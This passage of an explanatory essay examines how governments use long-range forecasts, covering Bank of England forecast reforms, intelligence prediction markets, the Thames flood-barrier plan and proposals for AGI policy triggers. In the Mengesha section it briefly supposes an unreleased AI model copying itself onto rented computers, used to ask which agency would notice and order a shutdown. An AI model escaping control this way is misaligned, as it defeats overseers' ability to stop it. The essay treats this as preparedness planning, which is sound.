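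When such a forecast showed inflation ending above 2% on the market's path for interest rates, traders learned to infer that the committee thought the path was too low. The general public could hardly have been expected to work this out.

Bernanke acknowledged that the Bank was already "assiduous" in stating its assumptions. So stating an assumption isn't enough, particularly when the forecasters doubt it will hold. He wanted the Bank to accompany such forecasts with "explanations and qualifiers sufficient to penetrate media coverage".

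Bernanke also proposed that the Bank regularly publish alternative scenarios, which repeat the forecast with a different assumption, such as higher energy prices or another path for interest rates. Readers can then compare the results to see how much the assumption matters, which a caveat alone doesn't show. The Norwegian, Swedish and New Zealand central banks go further and publish forecasts of their own interest rates. Bernanke left that decision for later, and Aikman and Barwell (2026) report that people who follow the Bank considered it one of the main questions he had left open.

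### What the Bank had put in place by 2026

The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review on the day it came out and said it would accept all twelve recommendations in stages, as the financial news service MNI reported. In November 2025, Bailey presented a new format in *Monetary Policy Press Conference* (2025). The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2025) called the central projection a "reasonable baseline" and added two scenarios, one with more persistent inflation and one with weaker demand. Each included illustrative interest rates, which the Bank described as "not promises". The report kept the fan charts, but the committee no longer skewed them to show the direction of the risks.

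In April 2026 the Bank went further than Bernanke had suggested. It published three scenarios and no central forecast because of the uncertainty caused by the Iran war (Reuters, 2026). In the speech *Central reservations*, committee member Taylor (2026) says that none of the three was what the staff or the committee would traditionally have called their best guess. He calculated the missing baseline and found that it fell between the two milder scenarios, A and B. The severe scenario, C, assumed energy prices that had only about a 5% chance of being exceeded, based on market pricing. Readers who took the middle scenario, B, as the central forecast would therefore have expected somewhat more inflation than the usual method implied.

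Taylor also defended the fan chart, arguing that uncertainty remains even if the Bank stops showing it. He suggested giving the public some guidance on how likely the scenarios are. In July the Bank of England brought back the central projection in its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), together with a milder and an adverse scenario. All three still assumed that interest rates would follow the market path, which was the assumption Bernanke had criticised most.

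The Bank also began publishing regular reviews of its past forecast errors, starting with its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). One method Bernanke recommended is to rerun an old forecast with the energy prices and interest rates that actually occurred. Suppose the Bank forecast inflation of 2%, the outcome was 8%, and the new run gives 6%. Wrong assumptions then account for four percentage points of the error, and the other two come from the model or the forecasters' judgement. According to Taylor, this kind of analysis attributes much of the Bank's largest error, in late 2022, to energy prices and other global factors.

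The method will be needed again. In February 2026 the Bank of England projected that inflation would return to about 2% in April and stay near there. By November, after months of rising energy prices, it expected about 5% by the middle of 2027. AI forecasters could test their models in the same way, by putting in what companies actually spent and how much computing power they used. Without such a test, forecasters and critics can't easily settle whether a miss came from the assumptions or the model.

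## Whether governments use long-range forecasts

Officials can use a forecast in three ways. They can change a decision because of it, as England's Environment Agency did when it brought forward the deadline for choosing London's next flood barrier from 2050 to 2040. The forecast can change how they see a problem without leading to a decision, which is roughly what happened when Vance read *AI 2027*. Or they can cite it to support a choice they have already made, as Sanders could do with the warnings that came two months after his bill.

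Researchers who study how governments use evidence call these instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use. Dates help to tell them apart, because a forecast can't have caused an earlier decision. They help less when the forecast came first, since officials may have wanted the policy anyway. Citation counts aren't conclusive either, because an official who needs to justify a decision has a strong reason to quote a forecast, while one whose views it has slowly changed may never mention it.

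### Crowd forecasts in American intelligence

Accuracy alone does not make officials use a forecast. In 2010, the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded options on world events. Suppose an option pays out $1 if a North Korean nuclear test takes place before some deadline, and nothing otherwise. If traders will pay 60 cents for it, they collectively put the chance of a test at about 60%, though the agencies used points instead of money. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports.

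The agencies' research arm, IARPA, also ran a forecasting tournament from 2010 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, asked people for probabilities directly and gave more weight to those with the best records. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reports that the team beat the classified market by 25% to 30%.

Hardly anyone used the results. One official estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the market only 10 to 20 times before its funding ran out in 2020. To find out why, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals with a median of 12 years in government.

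| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, including the lack of a responsible office | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Too little awareness that the forecasts were accurate | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Methods that were hard to understand | 8% |

No agency took permanent ownership of the market. The National Intelligence Council took it on and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job. Some analysts also had reasons to stay away. One interviewee thought middle managers might fear a permanent record of their mistakes, and an analyst had assumed that the forecasters were colleagues who didn't have enough work.

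The complaint about lack of interest is more awkward for forecasters. One interviewee said that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another thought the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Most of those who raised the problem believed a senior supporter could solve it, for instance by asking to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing. When asked directly, 60% of the interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement, though others expected this to become a formality.

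The percentages in the table are less reliable than they look. Samotin and colleagues mainly asked interviewees how to get new forecasting programmes past the research stage, so they had to infer the obstacles from the remedies people suggested. They counted an answer under an obstacle if any one of the researchers thought it belonged there. With 25 interviewees, the difference between 60% and 56% is one person.

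Ciocca and colleagues also conducted 25 interviews and found that officials wanted explicit percentages, perhaps rounded to the nearest five. This doesn't necessarily contradict the lack of interest in probabilities, because someone can prefer "60%" to "likely" and still find that neither helps with the choice at hand. The studies share an author and may share some interviews, so they aren't independent evidence where they agree.

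### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government launched a similar platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. A year later 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it, using only public information, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). By February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters and was comparing its answers on AI and other technologies with those of an American platform, INFER (2023).

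Ciocca and colleagues call Cosmic Bazaar a success. It clearly solved the problem of ownership, because the office that runs it, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, also sets standards for British analysts. But participation is weak evidence that assessments use the forecasts. The American market attracted about 44 forecasts per person over its life, compared with about 8 in Cosmic Bazaar's first year, and still had almost no effect on intelligence reports. Cosmic Bazaar's results are not public, so outsiders can't check whether British assessments cite it more often.

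AI timelines would probably meet more resistance than either platform did, because nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive. Most questions on both platforms are settled fairly soon, so the platforms' managers can answer doubts about accuracy with a track record.

### Obstacles to using scenarios and foresight

Scenario planning should suit long-range questions better, because it doesn't require officials to trust a single probability. But *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) argues that governments underuse AI scenarios because nobody turns them into statements of what a government must be able to do. The paper makes this criticism of the British government's scenarios for 2030, which describe possible futures but give much less guidance on how to act.

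Short political terms give ministers less reason to act on long-range forecasts. A minister who pays for a flood wall will usually have left office before it holds back a flood. Official procedures can also exclude distant risks. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, so an official could fully accept a forecast of AGI by 2030 and still have no place for it in the assessment.

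Officials may need an answer by the end of the week. The forum post *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes a policy official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. The Swift Centre, a forecasting group, therefore published forecasts for five AI scenarios and ran a competition to turn them into advice on a four-page template. This is a sensible response to the deadline, but rewriting forecasts as advice adds another step at which their conditions can be lost.

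Forecasters don't always write for a particular reader. Ciocca and colleagues say that earlier American programmes died out partly because they lacked a clear end user. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, a member of the group wrote that its top priority was being correct, followed by explaining its ideas to a wide audience, and that targeting powerful groups was "maybe third priority". That is a reasonable choice for a small research group, but it means someone else has to work out what a minister should do about the forecast.

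Governments can also act on a forecast and still prepare badly. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and officials prepared for one. Mengesha and colleagues note that officials did not plan for a disease that people without symptoms can spread, such as COVID-19. The forecasters were right to expect a pandemic, but officials planned too specifically for influenza.

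### How the Thames plan ties decisions to measurements

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan avoids several of these obstacles. The Environment Agency published it in 2012 to protect London and the estuary from tidal flooding until the end of the century. The defences protect 1.42 million people. Nobody knew how fast the sea would rise, so the planners listed the works London might need, estimated when it would need them, and arranged to revise the dates as measurements came in.

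The reasoning behind such a plan fits into a simple formula:

level at which to start work = level at which the new defence is needed − rate of rise × lead time

The lead time is the number of years needed to plan and build. In an invented example, a sea wall must be raised by the time the sea has risen 40 centimetres, and the work takes 15 years. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, work must start when the rise reaches 25 centimetres. If it rises by 1.5 centimetres a year, work must start at 17.5 centimetres. Planners can wait for evidence without committing to one forecast, but they have to watch how fast the sea is rising as well as its level.

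According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, every five years staff check indicators such as sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of homes, and every ten years they update the whole plan. The first check, reported in the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found that the sea had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected.

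The first ten-year review of the Thames Estuary 2100 plan led to a new version in April 2023. The table draws on the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade defences downstream of the Thames Barrier | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning those upgrades | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Upgrade defences upstream of the barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
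| Choose the barrier's replacement or upgrade | by 2050 | by 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | by 2070 | by 2070 |

According to *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had anticipated, so the 2070 date stayed. The agency brought the upstream deadline forward because of the barrier's gates. It can't maintain them properly if they close too often, so it needs to keep closures to an average of 50 a year or fewer. Higher walls upstream would let it leave the gates open during more high tides. The planners estimated future closures with a Monte Carlo simulation that combined sea-level rise with tides, storm surges and river flow, and based on the results, they decided to raise the walls 15 years earlier.

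The deadline for choosing a new barrier moved earlier because the agency now allowed 30 years for approval and construction instead of 20. It still expected to need the barrier in 2070. If officials learn that their response will take longer, a decision can become more urgent even though the forecast hasn't changed.

The dates may move again. On 6 August 2026 the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Eleven days later, РИА Новости's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) cited the Financial Times as reporting that London would have to build the new barrier 20 years early. 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений* opens with the same claim, but it also quotes the newspaper as saying that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, 10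 to 20 years early, because the gates close more often than expected. Both headlines make early replacement sound more certain than that. 72news.ru's says that London has decided to build early, and РИА Новости's gives only the 20-year figure.

If the new estimate is right, even this plan may have left the decision too late. With a 30-year lead time, a barrier for 2060 needs a decision by 2030, and one for 2050 needed a decision in 2020. The agency could presumably build faster in an emergency. No government has yet had to pay for the new barrier. So far, the plan has succeeded in making the agency responsible for a forecast and a set of dated decisions, and the agency changed the dates when the evidence changed.

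### Scenarios and conditional questions in RAND's advice

In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues advised governments to structure scenarios using AGI forecasts, ask forecasters conditional questions, and set observable triggers for reconsidering policy. Language models drafted most of the review, so even its confident paragraphs may have little support. The advice is worth checking against what has happened when governments tried similar approaches.

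The review says officials should ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures, rather than when AGI will arrive. It says they should favour measures that would be useful in most of those futures, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. This is sensible, and the influenza plans show the danger of preparing for only one future. But a government can't work out which measures would be widely useful from a set of scenarios alone.

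Mengesha and colleagues ask what a government would need to be able to do in each scenario. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented computers. Without predicting when this might happen, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power anyone would have to order a shutdown. Britain already tests 23 of its emergency response capabilities, so the approach isn't new to government.

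Their pilot starts with four kinds of threat, including loss of control and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind, they combined three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended, to get eight types of scenario. They then rated how useful various government capabilities would be. The ability to mobilise institutions quickly and the ability to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. However, they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, so the ranking is little more than an illustration.

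The recommendation to ask conditional questions addresses the complaint that forecasts are accurate but not useful. Sarma and colleagues write that officials who are given a 20% chance of an event learn little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. If forecasters instead estimate 22% without the policy and 12% with it, officials can compare the 10-point reduction with the policy's cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* similarly proposes a new crowd-forecasting programme for US intelligence that would predict the effects of interventions.

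Conditional forecasts can mislead in their own way, as an invented example shows. In it, half of all possible futures are dangerous and half are calm, and regulation reduces the chance of an AI disaster in both.

| | Chance of disaster with regulation | Chance of disaster without regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous future | 30% | 40% |
| Calm future | 5% | 10% |

Now suppose that governments regulate in 90% of the dangerous futures, because they see warning signs, but in only 10% of the calm ones. The chance of a disaster, given that governments regulate, is

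0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 5% = 27.5%,

and the chance given that they don't is

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%.

Both conditional forecasts are correct, yet an official who compared them would conclude that regulation doubles the risk. This comparison is misleading because the decision to regulate is itself a sign of danger. Forecasters can avoid the problem by answering as if a coin toss had decided the policy, but officials need to ask for that explicitly, because "What happens if we regulate?" can be read as a request for either kind of forecast.

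### Whether triggers would come in time

The third part of the advice is closest to the Thames plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider any policy based on longer timelines once AI can complete several-week software projects by itself or has automated more than half of AI research. They would base safety rules on what AI can demonstrably do and help for workers on measured effects on jobs, although governments would have to set up the payment system in advance. Support for research should continue whatever the timeline.

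The same review warns against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already reached milestones that once seemed remarkable, such as passing professional exams, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. This warning is slightly at odds with the call for clear triggers. The two are compatible if crossing a threshold only requires officials to meet and reconsider, as the ten-year reviews do on the Thames, though meeting also takes time.

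Speed is the most serious problem. The Thames formula assumes a steady rise, whereas the length of task that AI can complete has grown exponentially, so the equivalent formula is

trigger = threshold ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time).

Suppose a new law takes two years and must be in force when AI reaches a time horizon of 80 hours, or two working weeks. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows about 100-fold in two years, so legislators would have had to start when it was about 48 minutes, a level the leading models had already passed in early 2025. A legislator planning ahead at that time, using the seven-month doubling time METR then reported, would have planned to start at a little over seven hours. AI passed that level around the beginning of 2026, so the law would take effect in early 2028, but at the present rate AI will reach 80 hours in about May 2027.

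These horizons come from tests on which AI succeeds half the time, and the trend could slow. Still, the calculation supports the objection that triggers may come too late. Sarma and colleagues concede that observing and then updating may be unrealistic if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, and that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready.

Governments can reduce the problem by shortening the lead time. If legislators have already granted the necessary powers and an agency has hired the staff, a response might take three months instead of two years. AI's time horizon would grow by a factor of only about 1.8 in that time, and a trigger at 45 hours would be early enough. Most of this work has to be done before anyone knows whether it will be needed, which makes it hard to defend in a budget. Some of it, such as building the ability to test AI systems, would be useful even if AGI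 took decades.

Measurement is harder for AI as well. The Environment Agency can read a tide gauge, but the share of AI research that AI does is known mostly inside the companies, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence when METR studied it. People can also dispute whether AI has crossed a threshold. Some companies have made "if-then commitments", promising particular safety measures once a model reaches a defined capability. Mengesha and colleagues note that the companies' thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. If a trigger relies on a company's own report, the company has a reason to find that its model has not yet reached the threshold.

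### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts about AI can affect the outcomes they predict, because AI companies and governments respond to them. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The chip industry turned it into a shared schedule, and Gordon Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they missed it. A short AI timeline could similarly attract investment and talent, which would help it come true. It could also alarm a government into slowing development, which would make the predicted date wrong.

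In principle a forecaster can allow for this. Suppose the chance of AGI by some date is 60% if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each 10 percentage points in a published forecast provoke enough regulation to lower the chance by 2 points. Publishing 60% would lower the true chance to 48%, so the forecast would make itself wrong. The figure that remains correct after publication is 50%, because

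60% − 0.2 × 50% = 50%.

Nobody knows the size of the effect, or even its direction. The same forecast can persuade one government to regulate AI and another to race to build it. The American commission that proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI wanted the United States to race. Moore's law is a comparatively easy case because the chip makers all wanted the forecast to come true.

This makes it difficult to judge a warning afterwards. If a forecaster predicts AGI by 2028, a government slows development, and AGI hasn't arrived by the end of that year, critics will say the forecaster was wrong and the policy unnecessary. If the forecast was "AGI by 2028 if nobody slows development", the absence of AGI wouldn't refute it, because the condition was never met. But it wouldn't confirm the forecast either, so the government would still need other evidence that its intervention had made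 the difference.
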